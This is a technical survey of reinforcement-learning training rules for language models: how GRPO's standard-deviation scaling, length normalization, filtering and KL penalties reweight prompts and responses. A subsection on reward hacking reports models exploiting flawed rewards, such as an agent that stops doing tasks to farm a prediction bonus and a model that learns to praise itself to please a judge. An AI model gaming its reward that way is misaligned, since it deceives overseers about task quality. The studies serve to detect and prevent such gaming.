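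Okonkwo and colleagues prove for GRPO that discarding silent groups leaves the relative weights of questions unchanged if the replacements come from other randomly drawn questions. The same is true with a plain group baseline. All expected updates grow by the same factor, so weight does not shift toward questions of medium difficulty. If 44% of groups are silent, the factor is 1.8, and it rises as the policy learns to solve more of the training set. Dynamic sampling therefore keeps updates large late in training, much as whitening over the batch does.

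Redrawing responses to the same question until some are right and some are wrong does change the weights, and with GRPO this adds to the effect of dividing by the spread. With eight responses, GRPO's weight stays at 1.9 at a success rate of 50%, but rises from 2.3 to 4.1 at 10% and from 2.6 to 34 at 1%. For very hard questions, the weight is roughly inversely proportional to the success rate, as it is for $\log p$. Very easy questions gain just as much weight, because the code also keeps sampling until it finds a rare wrong answer.

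*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's filtering but amplifies the advantages of correct responses to hard questions.

The same reasoning applies to a mixture of tasks. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a paper on multilingual training, points out that a task's share of the retained groups is proportional to its share of the prompts times its rate of mixed groups. If two tasks each supply half of the prompts, and 80% of one task's groups are mixed but only 20% of the other's, the retained groups divide 80 to 20. The useful groups would divide the same way without the filter. Filling a separate quota for each task would restore the intended 50–50 split, but it would also change the weights. The actual mixture in the paper's two runs could not be reconstructed because the logs didn't identify the discarded groups.

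Xiong and colleagues' criticism that filtering keeps the model from learning hard questions is therefore only partly right. The filter removes no gradient, because the groups it drops had none. But it fills their places mostly with questions that already produce mixed groups, whereas Reinforce-Ada generates the extra responses for questions where successes are rare.

### Big-Math and a simulated run

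Bay and Yearick used the success rates in Big-Math to estimate how much the division matters on real questions. Without it, questions with a success rate below 10% or above 90%, which they call extreme, account for 13.9% of the total update size. With the division, in the large-group limit, their share rises to 24.7%, and the share of questions with success rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%.

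The calculation assumes that the contrast between right and wrong responses is equally large for every question, which may not be true of a real model. It also overstates the shift for ordinary group sizes. In a simulation with eight responses per question, dividing by the spread raised the share of the extreme questions from 14.3% to 17.0%.

That simulation covered 6,000 questions, with starting success rates drawn from Big-Math, and ran for 150 steps. Each question was a Bernoulli prompt with its own one-parameter policy, like the toy model in the first section. GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of questions to 99%, while Dr. GRPO stalled at 88%. A version of DAPO that resampled silent groups was the fastest, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples.

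Much of this gap may come from the overall step size. With eight responses, dividing by the spread makes the expected update 2.1 times as large for a question with a 50% success rate and up to 3.0 times as large for the most extreme questions. If both methods used the same learning rate, GRPO's expected updates were more than twice as large on every question, and only the remaining factor of up to 1.4 reflects a preference for extreme ones. A higher learning rate for Dr. GRPO would have made the test fairer. The result for DAPO depends on how the simulation replaced silent groups. The extra samples went mostly to the extreme questions, which suggests that the simulation redrew the same question and so gave those questions the much higher weights calculated above.

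A simulation of this kind can check the formulas and show how prompt weights change the order in which questions improve when nothing else differs between them. The measured share of silent groups followed $p^G + (1-p)^G$ almost exactly throughout the run, rising as the policy mastered more questions.

The simulation can't show whether those weights are good for a language model. Every question has its own parameter, so progress on one doesn't affect the others, and both methods would eventually solve them all. In a language model, practice on medium questions might teach skills that hard ones need, or effort on nearly hopeless questions might displace more useful learning. The simulation also has no test questions for measuring generalization and no new solution methods for its policies to discover. Bay and Yearick leave open whether the extra weight improves performance beyond the training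 questions. They name a full language-model run that records silent groups and update sizes by difficulty as the natural next test.

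## How averaging the loss over tokens affects response length

GRPO divides by the group standard deviation, which reweights prompts, and also divides each response's loss by its number of tokens. This length normalization changes the relative weight of long and short responses to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions in Dr. GRPO and blamed length normalization for making wrong answers longer.

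### Two wrong answers of different length

An ordinary policy gradient adds up the contributions of a response's tokens, each multiplied by the response's advantage. GRPO averages them instead. Suppose two wrong answers have 100 and 1,000 tokens, and both have an advantage of −1. With averaging, each token of the short answer gets a multiplier of −1/100 = −0.01 and each token of the long one gets −0.001, so the update penalizes each token of the short answer ten times as much. Dividing both sums by the same constant, say 1,000, gives every token a multiplier of −0.001.

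The effect reverses for right answers. With an advantage of +1, each token of the short answer gets +0.01 and each token of the long one gets +0.001. Length normalization therefore favors short answers among the right ones and long answers among the wrong ones.

Favoring short correct answers is harmful when good responses have to be long. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes this problem in a vision model that lists the objects in crowded images. A response that correctly detects about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, while a poor one that stops early may be a tenth as long. Length normalization gives the long response little credit per token, which pushes the model toward detecting fewer objects.

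*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* objects that Liu and colleagues consider the division by length but overlook that a longer response also has more terms in its sum. Longer responses do have more terms, and both wrong answers in the example get a total of −1. But a policy gradient should multiply the log-probability of each whole response by its advantage. Length normalization instead multiplies the long answer's log-probability by −0.001 and the short one's by −0.01, so the extra terms don't remove the bias.

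The paper nevertheless also concludes that wrong answers encourage longer responses, but for a different reason. Every complete response finishes with a special end token, and a negative advantage makes that token less likely where the response stopped. This happens whatever the loss is divided by, but length normalization penalizes stopping early more heavily, so stopping after 100 tokens gets ten times the penalty of stopping after 1,000. A negative advantage also lowers the probability of all the tokens that continued the response, so the end token alone doesn't determine whether responses get longer.

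### When the average length rises

According to a derivation in *Cliff* (2026), the net pressure in GRPO is toward longer responses exactly when right answers are longer on average than wrong ones.

A small model shows where length normalization makes a difference. Suppose the policy can change the probability of each response independently. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, describes how probabilities then move under a natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution over responses. A response's probability changes at a rate equal to that probability times the gap between the response's multiplier and the average multiplier. For 0/1 rewards with success rate $p$, multiplying these rates by the response lengths and adding them up gives the change in average length:

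$$p(1-p)\,\big(\bar L_+ - \bar L_-\big) \ \text{ without length normalization}, \qquad \bar L\,p(1-p)\,\big(h_- - h_+\big) \ \text{ with it}.$$

Here $\bar L_+$ and $\bar L_-$ are the mean lengths of right and wrong answers, $\bar L$ is the mean length of all answers, and $h_+$ and $h_-$ are the mean inverse lengths of right and wrong answers. The rule from *Cliff* holds exactly without length normalization. Length normalization makes the comparison one between mean inverse lengths, to which short answers contribute most.

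Suppose half of the answers are right and have 400 tokens, a quarter are wrong with 100 tokens, and a quarter are wrong with 1,000. Wrong answers average 550 tokens and right ones 400, so the ordinary gradient shortens responses. But the average inverse length is 0.0055 for wrong answers and 0.0025 for right ones, so the length-normalized update lengthens responses. The long wrong answers gain probability because their multiplier of −0.0005 is less negative than the average of −0.00075.

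This reversal requires some very short wrong answers alongside the long ones. If nearly all wrong answers are longer than the right ones, both updates shorten responses. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,518 tokens for right answers on MATH-500 and 11,519 for wrong ones. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the averages were 529 and 1,107. The paper doesn't give the average inverse lengths, so we can't tell from these averages alone whether length normalization would lengthen or shorten responses.

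### A baseline is no longer neutral

Length normalization also breaks the proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the pushes on different responses are no longer equal. Schwab shows that subtracting a baseline $b$ adds the term

$$-b\;\mathbb{E}_y\!\left[\frac{1}{L(y)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = -b\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_y\!\left[\frac{1}{L(y)}\right],$$

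where $L(y)$ is the length of response $y$. If $b$ is positive, this term lowers the average inverse length and so favors longer responses. The choice of baseline then affects what the policy learns, not only how noisy the updates are.

The problem is worse with a batch mean than with a per-prompt mean, because a batch mean leaves part of each prompt's offset in the advantages. With length normalization, that part no longer averages out over many batches. On an easy question, most rewards lie above the batch mean, and the positive offset favors shorter responses. On a hard question, the negative offset favors longer responses, whether or not the extra length helps to solve it. NVIDIA's FlashREINFORCE, which samples one response per prompt, combines a batch mean with per-response averaging, the combination that Schwab analyzes.

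### The Dr. GRPO experiment and the code audit

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions, wrote longer and longer responses during training. Many researchers took this as a sign of improving reasoning. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that response length changes very differently under different algorithms, which suggests that the algorithm is partly responsible for the growth.

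To test this, Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH training set, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, response length at first rose with the reward. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO's did not grow excessively. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were also substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was similar. Response length followed the same pattern in a comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining.

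The result fits the argument about length normalization but doesn't isolate its effect, because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. Dropping that division shifts weight between questions of different difficulty, which may need answers of different lengths. A run that removed only length normalization would have separated the effects of the two changes.

Liu and colleagues also inspected the PPO code in five open-source projects: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. All five divided each response's loss by its length, although PPO's formula calls for a sum over tokens. The practice predates GRPO, and Liu and colleagues suspect it came from pretraining code. In pretraining, text is packed into blocks of a fixed size, so dividing by the number of tokens divides by a constant. Responses in reinforcement learning vary in length, so the same division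 changes their relative weights. Dividing by a fixed number instead, such as the maximum response length, corrects this.

The audit matters for interpreting earlier experiments because some projects that reported growing responses used PPO rather than GRPO, but with code that contained the same length normalization.

Two further experiments point to wrong answers as a cause of long responses, though again neither isolates the effect of length normalization. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a fine-tuning method gave longer outputs when it trained on both right and wrong responses than when it trained on right ones alone. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that the model never solved, so every response got a reward of −0.5. Responses grew longer as the loss fell. However, a constant reward of −0.5 acts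 as a negative per-prompt offset, which in PPO can favor longer responses even without length normalization.

### Five averaging rules

Per-response averaging and a constant divisor are two of at least five rules in use. The table shows the factor by which each rule multiplies the loss of one token in response $i$, which has $L_i$ tokens. $G$ is the group size and $M$ is a constant such as the maximum length. The last four columns apply the rules to a group with two right answers, of 100 and 300 tokens, and two wrong answers, of 100 and 1,000 tokens. They show the size of a token's weight in each answer relative to that of a token in the longest answer.

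| Rule | Weight of a token | Right, 100 | Right, 300 | Wrong, 100 | Wrong, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per response (GRPO) | $1/(G L_i)$ | 10 | 3.3 | 10 | 1 |
| Per token (DAPO) | $1/\sum_j L_j$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant divisor (Dr. GRPO) | $1/(GM)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ΔL Normalization, $\alpha = 1$ | $L_i^{-1}/\big(M\sum_j L_j^{-1}\big)$ | 10 | 3.3 | 10 | 1 |
| ΔL Normalization, $\alpha = 0.75$ | $L_i^{-0.75}/\big(M\sum_j L_j^{-0.75}\big)$ | 5.6 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 1 |
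| Balanced Aggregation | $1/(G\bar L_+)$ or $1/(G\bar L_-)$ | 2.75 | 2.75 | 1 | 1 |

DAPO's per-token averaging divides the loss by the total number of tokens, which gives tokens within a group the same relative weights as a constant divisor would. As responses get longer during training, the divisor grows and the updates shrink, although Adam largely compensates for this. If the code computes the divisor separately for each group, tokens from prompts with long responses also get less weight than tokens from prompts with short ones.

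### ΔL Normalization

A constant divisor has a drawback because long responses produce noisy gradients. In *ΔL Normalization*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) assume, much as Hao and colleagues did for their length-weighted baseline, that the variance of a response's gradient is proportional to its length. They checked this with 128 responses from a 7-billion-parameter model to one mathematics question and found that the squared deviation from the mean gradient grew in proportion to length.

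If lengths are treated as fixed and every response's gradient estimates the same quantity, the least noisy average weights each response in proportion to $1/L_i$. For two responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens, these weights are 0.91 and 0.09. Dividing by a constant instead would make the noise 74% higher relative to the size of the average gradient. ΔL Normalization uses the low-noise weights, scaled so that they always add up to $1/M$. Setting $\alpha$ below 1 gives long responses more influence.

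He et al. call the method unbiased because its weights have a constant sum. This would be correct if response length were unrelated to the gradient, but the same response determines both. With $\alpha = 1$, the relative weights within a group are exactly those of GRPO, so ΔL Normalization favors short right answers and long wrong ones just as GRPO does. It only stops the overall size of a group's update from shrinking as responses grow.

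Their experiments are still useful because they changed the averaging rule and kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and on CountDown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The "long" runs allowed 8,192 tokens per response, and the others 3,072. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Rule | CountDown, 3B | CountDown, 3B, long | CountDown, 7B | Math, 3B | Math, 3B, long | Math, 7B |
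|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per response | 81.1 | 87.4 | 82.7 | 50.9 | 50.8 | 57.3 |
| Per token | 80.0 | 84.1 | 80.4 | 50.5 | 50.6 | 57.8 |
| Constant divisor | 78.1 | 81.9 | 79.0 | 50.2 | 49.8 | 57.6 |
| ΔL Normalization | 84.7 | 89.8 | 82.1 | 51.7 | 51.0 | 59.2 |

The constant divisor, the only one of these rules that is exactly unbiased, had the lowest accuracy in five of six settings. On CountDown, where many responses exceeded the length limit, runs with per-token averaging or a constant divisor typically had sudden jumps in the randomness of the policy's outputs, often with drops in accuracy. Lower noise seems to have mattered more there than an unbiased direction. On mathematics, the three older rules were within about one point of each other.

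ΔL Normalization did best in five settings, but its margin is probably somewhat overstated, because He et al. report the best checkpoint of each run and used $\alpha = 1$ for CountDown but 0.75 for mathematics. With 0.75, the 7-billion-parameter model reached only 79.7% on CountDown. GRPO and ΔL Normalization with $\alpha = 1$ weight the responses within a group identically, so the differences between the two methods on CountDown must come from step sizes, the balance between groups, or chance. Adding DAPO's dynamic sampling to ΔL Normalization raised the 3-billion-parameter model's CountDown result from 84.7% to 91.3%, a gain as large as the gap between the best and worst averaging rules.

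### Balanced Aggregation

In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) object to per-token averaging for a different reason. In the example group, the right answers have 400 tokens in total and the wrong ones 1,100, so wrong answers account for most of the tokens in the loss, a problem they call sign-length coupling. Their rule averages separately over tokens with positive advantages and tokens with negative advantages, then weights each average by the number of responses it covers. This balances right and wrong answers, but a long answer still counts for more than a short one of the same sign.

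An ordinary policy gradient also has sign-length coupling, because a long response has more tokens and all of them contribute to its log-probability. The coupling therefore isn't a bias in the statistical sense. Huang and colleagues support their argument with training curves in which the loss stays well above zero with per-token averaging and close to zero with the other two rules. This difference comes mostly from the arithmetic of averaging. At the first step on fresh responses, the loss in the example group is $(1100 - 400)/1500 = 0.47$ whatever the gradient is, so a nonzero loss doesn't show that the gradient is out of balance.

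They compared the rules within DAPO on two sets of mathematics problems, with 16 responses per problem and 500 training steps. The final accuracies, averaged over six mathematics and programming benchmarks, were:

| Model and training set | Per response | Per token | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
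| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

Balanced Aggregation finished first in three of the four settings. At the best point of each run, the three rules were less than 1.5 points apart, so Balanced Aggregation's main advantage was that it declined less late in training.

Per-token averaging reached a higher peak than per-response averaging with the 7-billion-parameter model on both training sets. With the smaller model, per-response averaging finished ahead on both. Huang and colleagues attribute this to response lengths. The larger model's responses varied more in length, which makes weighting all responses equally more harmful. The smaller model had a wider gap between the lengths of right and wrong answers, which strengthens sign-length coupling. This explanation is plausible, but two models that differ in many other ways are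 not enough to confirm it.

### What "unbiased" rules out

If a question has two right answers, one with 100 tokens and one with 1,000, moving probability from the long one to the short one doesn't change the success rate. The gradient of the success rate therefore doesn't favor either answer, but an update that multiplies their log-probabilities by different amounts does. So if the policy can adjust each response's probability independently, the expected update for a question follows the gradient of the success rate only if all right answers have the same weight and all wrong answers have the same weight.

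The weight of right answers may still differ from that of wrong ones. Schwab proves that with weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ and the success rate as the baseline, the expected update is

$$\big[(1-p)\,w_+ + p\,w_-\big]\,\nabla_\theta\, p,$$

which changes the weight of the question but not the direction of its update. In large groups, Balanced Aggregation has this property, with $w_+ = 1/\bar L_+$ and $w_- = 1/\bar L_-$. So do per-token averaging and the constant divisor. Per-response averaging and ΔL Normalization do not.

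An update can be both unbiased and neutral toward length if neutral means that every token has the same weight, since dividing the loss by a constant achieves both. Neutral could also mean that a response's total weight does not grow with its length. That requires dividing by something that increases with length, which biases the update, as the example of the two right answers shows.

*On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this conflict. According to Schwab, it studies when a correct gradient is compatible with length neutrality for different classes of policies, under explicit assumptions about what the policy can represent (realizability assumptions). The ordinary policy gradient remains unbiased despite such a result, since the derivation of REINFORCE holds for responses of any length,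 but an unbiased method has to give up length invariance in the theorem's sense. "Unbiased" describes the expected direction of the update, so an unbiased method can still make responses longer or shorter.

A biased update can lower the success rate in the worst case, but it isn't necessarily bad. Schwab gives an example with three possible responses: a failure with 100 steps, a success with one step and a success with 100 steps, with probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%. After subtracting the mean reward of 0.9 and dividing by length, the multipliers are −0.009, +0.1 and +0.001. The update raises the probability of the short success so much that the long success loses probability, and with ordinary softmax parameters some of that probability goes to the failure. In this example, the success rate falls only if the short success is at least 33 times shorter than the other responses. Schwab also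 checked 1,176 possible policies and found that the success rate fell for none of them at length ratios up to 10 and for 13% of them at a ratio of 100.

Even then, the damage can be temporary. Schwab built a small simulated decision process in which the length-normalized gradient initially points in the wrong direction, and trained a nine-parameter policy on it with 32 random seeds. The average reward started at 0.855. After 512 responses, it had risen by 0.021 with the ordinary gradient and fallen by 0.004 with length normalization. After 8,192 responses, it was 0.955 with the ordinary gradient and 0.971 with length normalization. Length normalization also finished with the higher reward when the learning rate was halved or doubled.

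## Scaling with learned and noisy rewards and a KL penalty

With a reliable 0/1 check, a small spread of rewards within a group means the policy almost always gets the question right or almost always gets it wrong. With a reward model, it can also mean that the responses are about equally good and the differences between their scores are mostly error. Dividing by the group standard deviation then amplifies that error.

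### Near-ties

Suppose a reward model scores four responses to one prompt 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03, and four responses to another prompt 0, 1, 2 and 3. The standard deviations are 0.0112 and 1.12. GRPO's normalization gives both groups the same advantages: −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the best response to the worst only about 51% of the time in the first group and 95% in the second.

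*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the problem by splitting each score into a true quality $f_i$ and an error with variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the scores in a group is then about $\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$, and errors account for a share

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2}$$

of the squared advantages. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 on every prompt, while true quality has a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 0.1 on another. The share of error is 8% on the first prompt and 90% on the second. If the code subtracts only the mean, the second prompt has small advantages, and errors make up 15% of the two prompts' squared advantages together. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both prompts the same total, and the share of error rises to 49%.

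The division scales the signal and noise within a prompt equally, so it doesn't change their ratio. It does harm by giving more weight to prompts where that ratio is poor. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training agents, proves that with noisy rewards and GRPO's division, the squared error of a prompt's gradient estimate is at least proportional to one over the variance of the prompt's rewards. The squared size of the gradient grows by the same factor, so here too the harm comes from how prompts are weighted.

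The effect of reward errors also depends on whether they are random. Random errors average out over many updates, so they mainly slow learning. A reward model, however, makes the same mistake every time it scores the same kind of response. That mistake is part of the expected gradient, so the policy learns to exploit it.

### Three ways to shrink near-ties

The simplest remedy is to raise the constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator from a tiny value to something like 0.1. Another is to divide the centered rewards by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch. A third is to skip groups whose spread is below a threshold, which extends the filtering of silent groups to groups that are nearly silent. For the two groups above, the best response gets these advantages:

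| Treatment | Scores 2.00 to 2.03 | Scores 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation, tiny $\varepsilon$ | +1.34 | +1.34 |
| Group standard deviation, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | +0.13 | +1.23 |
| Standard deviation over both groups | +0.02 | +1.90 |
| Skip groups with a spread below 0.05 | 0 | +1.34 |

A constant or threshold has the same units as the reward, so engineers must choose it again for each reward model. Using the batch spread avoids this, but prompts from a task with a wider scoring scale then dominate, as in the earlier example of translations and summaries. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* considers rewards estimated from the answers of a limited number of people. In a near-tied group, chance differences in who answered can decide which responses get positive advantages. Batch scaling shrinks these advantages by the ratio of the group's spread to the batch's.

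*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses a constant of 0.1 to prevent extreme values in near-uniform groups. It applies the constant to a different quantity, a score for signs of cheating in the model's hidden states, and uses that score to lower the advantages of suspicious responses.

None of these remedies distinguishes a small real difference from an error of the same size. A gap of 0.01 may be reliable, for example, if the reward is the fraction of test cases that a program passes. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) therefore assesses each response in two ways and uses both assessments to estimate how reliable the reward is. It reduces the influence of unreliable rewards on the group's statistics and gives smaller advantages to groups with low overall reliability. This requires the two assessments to have different errors.

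### Experiments on reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task better. Few experiments on reward hacking change only the normalization.

The most direct study is *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026). Wang trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, with 10 points for completing a task and 0 for failing. The model also earned a bonus when it got better at predicting what it would observe next. This bonus could change an episode's total reward by at most 0.1.

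When all attempts in a group fail, the bonus can account for most of the remaining differences. Because GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards, the bonus's coefficient $\lambda$ then cancels, and a tiny bonus has the same effect as a large one. The model learned to stay in situations that it could predict perfectly and stopped completing tasks. Reducing $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.01 did not prevent this. The success rates near the end of training were:

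| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no bonus | 49.5% |
| GRPO with the bonus | 1.0% |
| GRPO with the bonus, groups of only failures dropped | 39.6% |
| Mean subtraction only, with the bonus | 51.6% |
| Mean subtraction only, no bonus | 52.6% |

These figures come from one random seed per row, with a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the collapse is clear but the differences among the last three rows are less certain. In another run, Wang replaced the bonus with random numbers of similar variance that the model could not influence. Success fell to 23.4%, but training did not collapse completely, so amplified noise was harmful but less so than an amplified reward that the model could exploit.

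The amplification was unusually strong in this setup because the code standardized the rewards of all the steps in a group together, up to 200 values. Advantages reached 5 to 9, whereas with one reward for each of four responses they could not exceed 1.73. The bonus came from an automatic check, so the experiment does not involve errors from a learned reward model.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* compares training with and without division by the standard deviation, keeping everything else the same, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on open-ended prompts with a learned Bradley–Terry reward model. Removing the division raised the win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 from 57.0% to 61.2% and the creative writing score on Arena-Hard from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the confidence intervals for the latter overlap slightly. On mathematics with 0/1 rewards,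 the division made little difference. These results fit the explanation based on noisy scores, but GPT-4o judged the chat and creative writing responses, and it may share some of the reward model's biases.

Other studies of reward hacking do not settle what role dividing by the standard deviation plays. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with GRPO and found that scores kept rising while images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark. They attribute this to the division turning nearly equal scores into large advantages. They instead compared the images in pairs and used each image's win rate as its reward, which raised the overall score on their own benchmark from 63.6 to 69.5.

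But GRPO still divides by the standard deviation of the win rates. If a judge ranks eight images consistently, their win rates run from 0 to 1 and the best image gets an advantage of +1.53, even if the images are nearly identical. So the improvement must come from more reliable comparisons rather than from smaller advantages for near-ties.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known flaw to a language-model judge, such as a bonus for responses that praise themselves. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the flaw in six of eight settings. Once it had started, the behavior spread at nearly the same speed with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. The researchers attribute this to how difficult the rewarded feature is to produce. All of their runs used GRPO, whose division by the group's standard deviation could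 also contribute, since it cancels the size of the bonus in groups whose other scores are nearly equal. Repeating the runs without the division would help to separate the two explanations.

### A weaker KL penalty where scores are close

The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy from exploiting a reward model's errors. As the first section showed, dividing the reward but not the penalty by a number has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying $\beta$ by that number. GRPO divides each prompt's rewards by their own standard deviation and keeps the penalty as a separate term in the loss. If the spread $\sigma_x$ of prompt $x$ stays fixed, the objective for the prompt is therefore proportional to

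$$\mathbb{E}_y[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\sigma_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The effective KL penalty is 100 times weaker for a prompt with a reward spread of 0.01 than for one with a spread of 1. The policy can therefore move furthest from the reference model on prompts whose responses score almost the same, where the scores are least trustworthy.

For example, suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and the reference model gives equal probability to two responses. If their scores differ by 2, the standard deviation is 1, so the optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 98% whether or not the scores are divided by the standard deviation. If their scores differ by only 0.02, that probability is 51% without the division and 98% with it.

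In practice, the spread shrinks as the policy comes to favor one response, which weakens the penalty further. With groups of eight, reward and penalty balance when the policy chooses the better response with a probability of about 99.5%, according to the formula for $w_G(p)$ from the section on prompt weights. With very large groups, the policy would end up always choosing the better response.

With 0/1 rewards, $\sigma_x = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. In large groups, the effective KL coefficient is therefore $0.5\beta$ when $p$ is 50% and about $0.1\beta$ when $p$ is 1% or 99%.

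*GIFT* (2025) illustrates the same dependence. Its method standardizes the rewards within each group, does the same to the rewards implied by the policy's probabilities relative to the reference model, and trains the policy to make the two match. In its example, the same policy is a solution for rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with a KL coefficient of 1, and for rewards of 0, 2 and 4 with a KL coefficient of 2.

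GRPO's usual penalty also differs from the one in the standard objective. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, it affects the final policy essentially like a KL divergence with the policy and the reference model swapped. The argument about $\beta\sigma_x$ holds for either penalty. If the code uses the standard divergence and only subtracts the mean, the final policy is similar to the one from ordinary preference training.

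### Putting the KL penalty in the reward

The code can instead subtract the KL penalty from each response's reward before normalizing, which keeps the balance between reward and penalty at the chosen $\beta$ as long as the responses differ clearly in reward.

The KL penalty causes a different problem in groups whose rewards would otherwise be equal. Suppose four correct answers all score 1, and their log-probability ratios $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ are 2, 4, 6 and 8. With $\beta = 0.001$, the penalized rewards are 0.998, 0.996, 0.994 and 0.992, and GRPO converts them to advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The advantages would be the same with $\beta = 0.1$, because $\beta$ cancels just as $\lambda$ did in Wang's experiment. The group therefore pulls the policy toward the reference model with an update of the usual size. Such groups become more common as the policy learns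 to answer more questions reliably.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, object to putting the penalty in the reward because GRPO maximizes a curved function of the success rate, and subtracting the penalty before applying that function gives a different result from subtracting it afterward. They report that training collapsed when they put it there. *ARES* (2025), a paper on reasoning about images and text, adds that this placement increases the variance of the advantages, because the penalty varies randomly between responses.

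The usual loss term has its own defect. It penalizes each token for its own log-ratio but ignores that an early token changes which tokens follow, and so changes their penalties too. Yao and colleagues therefore compute the advantage from the reward alone and then subtract the penalty from each token onward:

$$A_i - \beta \sum_{j \ge t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,j} \mid x, y_{i,<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,j} \mid x, y_{i,<j})},$$

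where $t$ is the position of the token in response $i$. REINFORCE++ uses the same sum but standardizes over the batch afterward. In their main experiments on mathematics with a large model, Yao and colleagues found that the new penalty improved the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. The policy also stayed closer to the reference model than with the usual loss term. The method corrects how the penalty is shared among tokens, but the reward is still divided by $\sigma_x$ and the penalty is not, so the effective coefficient still varies between prompts.

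### Overconfident predictions of chance events

Dividing by the group standard deviation can also bias a policy toward the wrong answer when rewards depend on chance. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no event. The reward for predicting $\hat q$ is $\log \hat q$ if the event happens and $\log(1-\hat q)$ if it doesn't. The average reward is highest when $\hat q$ equals the true probability $q$, so training should favor predicting $q$.

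All predictions in a group face the same outcome, and this causes the trouble. Suppose the event has a probability of 70% and a group of two contains the predictions 0.7 and 0.8. If the event happens, 0.8 earns 0.13 more. If it doesn't, 0.8 earns 0.41 less. With only the mean subtracted, the average advantage of the prediction 0.8 is

$$0.7 \times 0.067 - 0.3 \times 0.203 = -0.014,$$

so training correctly favors 0.7. With GRPO's division, the advantage of 0.8 is +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't, which averages +0.4. The division erases the larger penalty for being confidently wrong, which is what makes honesty the best policy.

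For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec approximate the average GRPO advantage as

$$\frac{q}{\sigma_1}\big(\log \hat q - \mu_1\big) + \frac{1-q}{\sigma_0}\big(\log(1-\hat q) - \mu_0\big),$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards when the event happens, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are those when it doesn't. The true advantage is the same expression without the two divisions. When most predictions lie above 0.5, $\sigma_0$ is larger than $\sigma_1$, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for it.

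If the predictions lie close together around a value $m$ with a small standard deviation $s$, the effect becomes simple. The slope of $\log \hat q$ is $1/m$ and that of $\log(1-\hat q)$ is $-1/(1-m)$, so $\sigma_1 \approx s/m$ and $\sigma_0 \approx s/(1-m)$. The average advantage then changes with $\hat q$ at the rate

$$\frac{q}{m} - \frac{1-q}{1-m} \ \text{ without the division,} \qquad \frac{2q-1}{s} \ \text{ with it.}$$

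Without the division, the rate is zero when $m = q$, so predictions settle at the true probability. Dividing removes $m$ from the rate, so predictions keep rising whenever the event is more likely than not and keep falling otherwise. The same calculation works for the Brier score, where the reward is minus the squared error and where Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias numerically.

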